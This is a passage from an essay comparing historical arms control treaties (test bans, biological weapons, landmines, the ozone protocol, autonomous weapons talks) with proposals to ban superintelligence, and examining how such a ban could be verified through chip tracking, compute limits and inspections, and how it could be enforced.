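Ending the fallout also removed what had most alarmed the public about testing, and a full ban took another 33 years to negotiate. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That summer, India blocked the text of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty at a UN negotiating body in Geneva, which could act only by consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996.

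This got round one veto, but the treaty gives each of 44 named states another, because it enters into force only when all of them have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, so the treaty is not in force even though 179 states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

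Even so, testing has almost stopped. More than 2,000 tests took place before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). India and Pakistan conducted the rest in 1998.

The large nuclear powers could stop testing because they had another way to maintain their weapons. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* reports that the directors of the American weapons laboratories have concluded that explosive tests are not necessary to keep the arsenal reliable. The laboratories rely on computer simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Data from more than a thousand earlier American tests make those simulations more trustworthy. A country building its first bombs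 has no such data and gives up much more by not testing.

The restraint has become less secure. In October 2025 President Trump accused other countries of testing and said the United States would test "on an equal basis". His energy secretary later said this did not mean nuclear explosions. The day after Trump's statement, 172 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting the treaty and only the United States voted against it, according to InDepthNews. Russia has said it will resume testing only if the United States does. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still warning that one new test could set off an arms race.

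The suspicions are hard to settle because the treaty bans explosions of any nuclear yield, including those too small to detect reliably. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, says its sensors can pick up even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere, but Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), a brief from an arms control research project, describes the tests at issue as very low-yield and nearly undetectable. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that the United States has alleged that China carried out an explosive test at its Lop Nor site. If the treaty were in force, members could request an on-site inspection. The negotiators of 1963 avoided this kind of dispute by banning only what their instruments could detect.

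### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that such a cheap weapon would mainly help poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It forbids members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, and fewer than a dozen states remain outside it.

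The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto, as the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. By the higher estimates, more than 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak in the 1980s. Scientists turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons and genetically engineered some germs to resist antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one factory in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax within ten months of an order to mobilise.

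Alibek also described plans to load smallpox and plague onto long-range missiles for use in an all-out war. Historians have found much less evidence about when Soviet leaders would have used these weapons than about why the programme began. Many officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and leading biologists saw military money as a way to catch up with the West in genetics.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments had no right to visit, and they did not learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end, but Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

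Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the American government rejected it in 2001. The government argued that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence work. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so an inspection might prove little.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is one of the closest precedents for the unilateral stop that Häggström wants from an AI company. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons within three years, but then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The United States lost little because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that had given up superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent.

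The Biological Weapons Convention has had some effect. No government now claims a right to have germ weapons, and none has used them on a large scale in war since 1972. But armies had doubts about these weapons anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from the treaty.

### Landmines without the great powers

Antipersonnel mines can kill people for decades after a war. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, agreed only to limit the use of these mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

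The treaty greatly reduced production of antipersonnel mines, which more than 50 countries once made. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the anti-mine campaign's latest annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*, lists 15 producers or possible producers, all outside the treaty. Only five appear to be actively producing or developing mines: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade has almost ended. Although the United States had not joined, it stopped making these mines in the 1990s and largely stopped using them.

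The effect on casualties is harder to measure. In the mid-1990s campaigners estimated about 26,000 victims a year, but this was not a count. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025) counts 165,724 recorded casualties from the treaty's start in 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year. Recorded casualties fell to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again with new wars. In 2025 there were 6,929 recorded casualties, slightly above the average. These figures also include victims of other unexploded weapons, which the treaty does not cover, and researchers now find cases they would once have missed.

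Half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar with 1,891 and Syria with 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Afghanistan had the most of any member, almost 500. The difference suggests that the ban protects people, but countries at war are also the least likely to join a ban. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines, and a treaty between governments does not bind militias.

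No member left the Mine Ban Treaty for a quarter of a century. Then, in 2025, five countries on or near Russia's border gave notice of withdrawal: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. The five governments cited the security situation in their region, where Russia had used mines extensively since invading Ukraine in 2022. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

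The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028. The number Poland intends to acquire is more than a quarter of all the mines that treaty members have destroyed.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow a country at war to withdraw until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty during the war, which the treaty does not allow either, and it has since made and used new mines, including some that drones drop. The rule was meant to keep members bound when mines would be most tempting, but it also gives a country that expects a war a reason to leave while still at peace.

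Three countries, including Lebanon, which was in the middle of a conflict, joined the mine ban treaty while the five were leaving, so it still has 162 members. Most of the world has kept the ban, but the members that left were among those with the strongest military reason to want mines. If one or two such members left an AI treaty, that could restart a race. They could also act sooner than Finland, which has to set up mine production first. A state that had kept its chips running for ordinary purposes could begin a forbidden training run on the day its membership ended.

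### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with two dozen signatories and a plan to halve the use of CFCs. Members later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

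The economist Scott Barrett used the protocol as his main example of success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that because nobody can force a state to keep a treaty, a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version of his model shows how hard this is. Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 2.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all the countries cut, each gains 100 − 2.5 = 97.5. But a country that cuts alone pays 2.5 for a benefit of 1.

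Three countries can form a stable treaty, in which each gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would each be paying 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop cutting as well, and the one that left would lose its 0.5. A fourth member has no such reason to stay. The other three would carry on without it, so by leaving it would save 2.5 and lose only 1. In general,

members of a stable treaty = cost of a cut / benefit of one cut to each country, rounded up.

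In this model, many countries join a treaty mainly when even full cooperation would gain them little. If a cut cost 89.5, for example, the stable treaty would have 90 members, but each would gain only 0.5, and full membership would bring each country just 10.5.

The Montreal Protocol avoided this result partly by restricting trade. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and the restrictions later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country loses 0.05 for each country it can no longer trade with. If 65 of the other 99 countries are members, a country that stays out loses 65 × 0.05 = 3.25. If it joins, it loses 34 × 0.05 = 1.70 from ending trade with the outsiders and a net 1.5 from cutting its emissions, for a total of 3.20. It therefore loses slightly less by joining, though with only 64 other members it would lose slightly more.

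The treaty has a tipping point at 65 members. Countries would rather stay out until membership reaches that level, after which each new member gives the rest a stronger reason to join. Once everyone has joined, a country that left would save 1.5 and lose 4.95. The Montreal Protocol made such a point easier to reach by not taking effect until at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to act alone.

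A threat to restrict trade works only if others believe it. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because the restrictions also protected its members. Without them, CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their goods back to members (leakage). Members therefore had their own reason to carry out the threat, though they rarely needed to.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, since they had done little to cause ozone depletion and some could not easily pay for new equipment. In 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to cover the additional costs of switching, and it has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was agreed.

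The ban on CFCs would not have gone so smoothly without substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop replacements within about five years if regulation created a market for them. It could also expect to earn more from the new chemicals than from CFCs, which many firms made cheaply, so even the companies most exposed to a ban could profit from it.

The American government had strong reasons to act even without a treaty. Barrett cites Environmental Protection Agency estimates that put the cost to the United States at $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting its CFC emissions alone would still have brought the United States, the largest user of CFCs, about $1.4 trillion in benefits, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

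### Catching the CFC cheats

The protocol had long since succeeded when scientists found signs of cheating on CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so scientists could predict how fast its level in the air should fall. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a US government atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

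That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its checks. By 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the cheating began. Most of the remaining emissions come from old foam and equipment.

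The factories could not stop the gas from spreading, so monitoring stations outside China could identify the region it came from without anyone's permission, but this took more than five years. The delay did limited harm because a few years of extra emissions set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The cheats were also private firms, and their government, which gained nothing from the foam, was willing to shut them down. If a government were itself running the forbidden programme, as in the Soviet case, an accusation from abroad might not end it.

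### The talks on autonomous weapons

No government has yet brought most others into negotiations on a superintelligence treaty. The nearest thing to an AI ban under discussion at the United Nations concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Such a ban would cover one use of AI but not its development. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that Canada left in order to ban landmines.

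The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. In practice, objections have come repeatedly from the same few states. In 2021 Russia, the United States, India and Israel were the main countries that kept a majority from opening negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

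In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. Opponents of new law include most of the countries with the technology to build the weapons. They say that existing humanitarian law, which already forbids attacks on civilians, is enough.

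The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what followed from a treaty supporter's point of view. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed alternatives to all of its main terms. On Friday night supporters replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had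 been removed.

The final text gives a group of experts two years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that she thinks the way to a binding treaty remains open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The text goes further than the vague mandate of 2021, but the experts' work is subject to the same consensus rule, so the states that weakened the text can also block whatever the experts propose.

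Russia did most of the obstructing, but Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian, says Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept. A government gives up very little by voting for negotiations at the UN, so the 163 votes probably overstate how many would accept strict limits on their own forces.

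Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the same forum prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army used them widely. Few commanders thought they needed such weapons, and the ban still let them use lasers for aiming and dazzling. Autonomous drones are much more useful because they can finish an attack even when the enemy jams their radio link. Campaigners say armies have already used such weapons in some conflicts.

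The majority could instead write its own treaty, as it did for landmines, or take a text to the General Assembly, as supporters of the test ban did. Løvold thinks governments serious about the problem will now have to go elsewhere. Such a treaty could stigmatise the weapons and influence some states outside it. But it would start without the main military powers, and members could not easily check on one another, because a drone that waits for a human's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

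### What made the difference

Treaties with more members did not reliably work better. Nearly every state joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but one of its sponsors broke it on an enormous scale. The full test ban has never entered into force, yet almost no state has openly broken it. Whether states had substitutes for what they gave up seems to have mattered more. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground in 1963 and later relied on simulations, and manufacturers had replacements for CFCs. Poland and Finland left the mine treaty when they decided that their other weapons were not enough. Six efforts are too few to prove a rule, and several conditions changed together in each.

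A ban on superintelligence could borrow Barrett's methods. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and could offer poorer countries money or a share of the benefits of existing AI in return for joining. Ordinary AI might be enough for a company that wants profits or a government that wants better medicine. But a government that wanted superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals would give it up only if it thought the system too dangerous to use, or expected its rivals to find out and respond in time.

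| Treaty | Who stayed out | Could others see cheating? | Were there substitutes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | France and China | Yes, from debris in the air | Yes, underground tests | Fallout fell sharply, but testing increased |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Very few states | Hardly, with no inspections | Nuclear weapons, for some | Huge secret Soviet programme, but no large-scale use in war |
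| Ozone, 1987 | Nobody, in the end | Yes, from air samples, after some years | Yes, new chemicals | CFCs almost eliminated, and illegal emissions fell after discovery |
| Full test ban, 1996 | Nine states whose ratification it needs | Yes, except for very small tests | Yes, simulations, for experienced powers | Not in force, but very few tests |
| Landmines, 1997 | The United States, Russia, China, India and others | Often, once armies lay the mines | Partly, other weapons | Far fewer producers, then five withdrawals in 2025–26 |
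| Autonomous weapons, under discussion | The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules | Hardly, since the difference can be software | Partly, drones under human control | No treaty, and two more years of talks |

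## Could a worldwide ban be checked and enforced?

Scientists detected banned CFC-11 production by sampling the air, but a forbidden training run leaves no trace in the air, so a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need other ways to check on its members. The most complete design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

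### What the draft would forbid

The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and less than DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. To use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 operations. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them, so the draft would not recall them.

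Chips are the second target. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspection. Each government would have 120 days to find such groups on its territory. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

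The draft also restricts research into making general AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training over many sites, or producing better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the system and act only when both countries agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

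### What inspectors could find

Large data centres are easy to detect. They need substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph, they give off a lot of heat, and many appear in public reports. The table combines the draft's estimates of training time and visibility with a power demand of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Size in H100s | Power | Time to pass 10^24 operations | Chance of finding it |
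|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 hours | Very good |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | 117 days | Poor |
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 2 years | Very poor |

The times assume that each chip performs almost 10^15 useful operations a second, a rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At 4 × 10^14, the times would be about two and a half times as long. Either way, a site with 1,000 chips could break the limit within a month while using no more power than a modest factory.

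New chips are easier to track than hidden ones. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and very few companies supply the lithography machines and memory. A country would struggle to copy that supply chain in secret, though China is openly building its own.

The chips that already exist are a harder problem, since smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them without leaving honest records. Investigators could start with sales records, electricity data and interviews with technicians. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's rival proposal, gives an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. But the danger depends on how many chips are missing, not on their share of the total. If China had 3 million H100-equivalents, a figure within the range of current estimates, the missing 1.5% would be 45,000.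 Gathered in one place, they would pass 10^25 operations in less than three days. They would more likely be scattered among unrelated owners, unless the government had hidden them.

A large training run could still be done on chips scattered across many sites. A hundred buildings with 15 H100s each would have 1,500 chips in total, though each building would be below the draft's limit. Even if slow connections cut their efficiency to a fifth, the chips would pass 10^24 operations in about 39 days. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors could enforce that rule only if they knew the buildings were connected.

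*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A state that wanted to break a treaty would probably avoid large sites because they are easy to find.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Member countries would still use AI chips for permitted work, so inspectors would have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. In a November 2024 survey of possible methods, Scher and Thiergart found that most were not ready and needed years of research. Some of that research has since started.

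Site visits, chip counts, cameras, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers need no new technology. These methods show where the chips are and may bring in tips, but camera footage of servers cannot reveal what they are computing.

One way to check compliance is to account for how chips are used. The operator logs what every chip did, inspectors verify the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The logs must be very thorough. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, so ruling out a run of 10^24 operations means accounting for 96% of the site's work over that period, or 99.7% over a year.

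Inspectors could verify a log by rerunning a sample of the recorded jobs and checking whether the results matched. But the operator's data and model would have to be sent to a computer that neither government could use to steal them. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could identify training from power use alone if a capable state tried to disguise it.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange huge sets of corrections to the model's parameters, but a group of chips answering a user's question needs to receive and send only a little text. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within small groups and very slowly with anything outside, which would require only minor changes to existing technology. In their example, each group has 128 chips. This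 would stop the largest training runs but would not by itself enforce the draft's much lower limit, because one such group of H100s could pass 10^24 operations in about three months.

Other methods depend on the chips themselves. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each answer limits how far away it can be. It would sign each answer with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A tamper-proof guard processor attached to each chip could check the chip's work without revealing the data. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected mechanisms that could withstand a competent state to take two to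 five years. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away.

Physical access can make up for some of the missing tools. Where it can't, and inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch it off. A ban could therefore begin before better tools existed, but it would leave some data centres idle.

### Why the limit would have to keep falling

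As training methods improve, a fixed compute limit allows more and more capable models. If the number of operations needed for a given result falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years

operations needed = operations needed today / r^t.

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in three years. At a rate of 6, it would take 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22. The table also shows how long the training would take on 16 H100s, the largest group that could stay unmonitored under the draft.

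| Years from now | Operations, rate of 3 | Time on 16 H100s | Operations, rate of 6 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 20 years | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9 months | 4.6 × 10^22 | 34 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 30 days | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1 day |

The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves a tenfold margin below 10^25 FLOP, but better algorithms would use up that margin in 2.1 years if their efficiency tripled every year, and in about 15 months if it grew sixfold every year.

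Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would also have to lower the number of chips they leave unmonitored. If that number fell to a third of its previous level each year, an allowance equivalent to 16 H100s today would shrink to less than one H100 in three years and roughly one expensive gaming card in four. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty therefore restricts research, a step they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea.

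The rates are very uncertain. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that range would reduce 10^25 to between 1.7 × 10^24 and 6.8 × 10^22. Progress is also uneven. The same team estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

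The figures in the table may also be too pessimistic. Companies made the past gains while publishing freely and running larger and larger experiments, and a ban that worked would slow both. Some improvements may help only very large models, in which case a secret project with 16 chips would gain less from them. Governments would still have to set the limit without knowing which of these effects was strongest.

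Counting training operations also leaves out what people do with finished models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing AI could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption looks weaker now that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to its own use of AI. If models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask them to do as well as how people train them, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

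### Policing ideas

Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Suppose a company that makes software for reading X-rays finds a way to train its model on half the data. The draft treaty permits medical AI, but the same method might make a general model cheaper to train. An official would have to decide whether the company could publish the method, use it or continue the work. The draft gives these decisions to a research division, which could also change what research is legal as the field changed. That flexibility is probably necessary, but researchers could not be sure that a legal project would stay legal.

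American law offers some precedent for controlling ideas. Since 1946, it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

Scher and colleagues argue that the number of people to watch is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the next important idea could come from someone outside the few hundred.

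Secrets are also easier to keep in small groups. If each member of a secret project had a 0.1% chance of exposing it each year, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 63% annual chance of exposure, while one with 50 staff would have a 5% chance. Even large projects can stay hidden in a closed society, as the Soviet germ-weapons programme did for 16 years. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice any large effort that needs many researchers and chips, but they are less confident that agencies would notice a few people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

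### How Plan A differs

The AI Futures Project published its own design, Plan A, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would do this by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

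The two plans treat chips similarly. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need further permission. The data centres would also need very strong protection against hackers.

The plans take nearly opposite approaches to research. The draft treaty would stop people from working on or sharing better general methods. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their methods, so nobody would gain much by racing to a secret discovery. Regulators would also try to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because they can count only the training runs.

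Openness would help outsiders spot dangerous work, and officials would not have to police what scientists tell each other. But it would also give any secret project the world's best methods. The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms are information and hard to contain. Under the draft treaty, a secret project would have to make its own discoveries, but the treaty relies on a research ban that may not fully contain new methods.

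The group modelled a hidden Chinese programme operating during Plan A, with its computers under a hydroelectric dam, and concluded that it would probably fail. But in *Additional research for Plan A*, the group writes that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists tools that somebody still has to build, including equipment to convert existing chips so that they can run models but not train them, and ways to audit an AI system without seeing private data.

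Better evidence would not settle every dispute. An unexplained gap in a data centre's log could be a clerical error or the first sign of a secret programme, and someone would have to decide which. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A makes computing visible without setting out how the two governments would decide how to respond to what they saw. The draft treaty does have procedures, but they give the final decision to the two countries most likely to be in dispute.

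The planners do not expect Plan A to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually put its chances at 3% to 15%. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be 6.3% a year, and the agreement would have only a 27% chance of surviving intact for 20 years. The draft treaty is a different agreement and could be sturdier or weaker, but it might need to last for decades, and even a small yearly risk becomes large over that time. Gan's result is more pessimistic, since a pause can become too expensive to monitor within two years.

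### Secrets at the inspected sites

Governments may refuse inspections even if they have nothing to hide about AI. The same data centre could hold a bank's records, a company's unreleased model and an army's war plans. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out a forbidden training run might also learn some of these secrets, and the United States and China would each be admitting inspectors from its main rival.

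The draft deals with this by using more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites and giving foreigners less access to them. The obvious candidates would be military and intelligence data centres, which are also where a government would be most likely to hide a secret programme. The rule that makes the treaty acceptable to armies therefore weakens it where cheating is most dangerous. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by researchers at Oxford, is optimistic about some kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons.

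Nuclear treaties have managed similar conflicts. Under the missile treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories and weigh or scan vehicles as they left, but could not go inside. This worked because a missile is too big to smuggle out. But an AI model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

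Technology may reduce the conflict. Some chips can already run a program inside a sealed area meant to hide the data even from the computer's owner, so two governments could agree on a test and see only the result. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not be secure enough against a well-equipped state.

### Who would punish a nuclear power?

The draft lets its two leading members, the United States and China, block its strongest inspections. A country that suspects a secret site in another can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared site. The host has to grant access within 24 hours, but only after the executive council has agreed by consensus, so either leading member could veto a visit to a suspected site on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, instead lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters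 of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

If China and the United States could not agree, each would have to rely on its own spies and its own means of pressure. Under the draft, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member could act on credible evidence, and the others would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

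Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and then built a bomb despite sanctions. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, and a strike on a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war.

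A rough calculation shows when such a threat would be believable. Let s be the chance that the evidence of cheating is right, p the chance that the forbidden programme would cause human extinction, and q the chance that an attack on it would lead to nuclear war. Attacking is the less dangerous choice only if

q < s × p × (harm of extinction / harm of nuclear war).

Suppose the evidence is 50% reliable, the programme has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and extinction would be twice as bad as nuclear war. An attack would then make sense only if its chance of causing a nuclear war was below 10%. Leaders who thought extinction was nearly certain would accept a much larger risk, and knowing this might deter a cheat. But a government willing to cheat presumably thinks the danger is small, and it may assume that its rival secretly agrees.

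There would also be little time to respond to a violation. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and in that time a site with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 4 × 10^25 operations. Building a superintelligence from that start would probably take much longer, but nobody knows how much. Scher and colleagues considered having the world's AI chips destroyed, which might give a decade or more of warning, but decided that the benefits of keeping the chips were too great.

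Plan A relies less on bombs. Cryptographic software would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time. The two countries would also put data centres in third countries, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. A government that broke the deal would risk losing its newest computers without its rival having to attack its territory. The draft treaty leaves mutual off-switches as an option.

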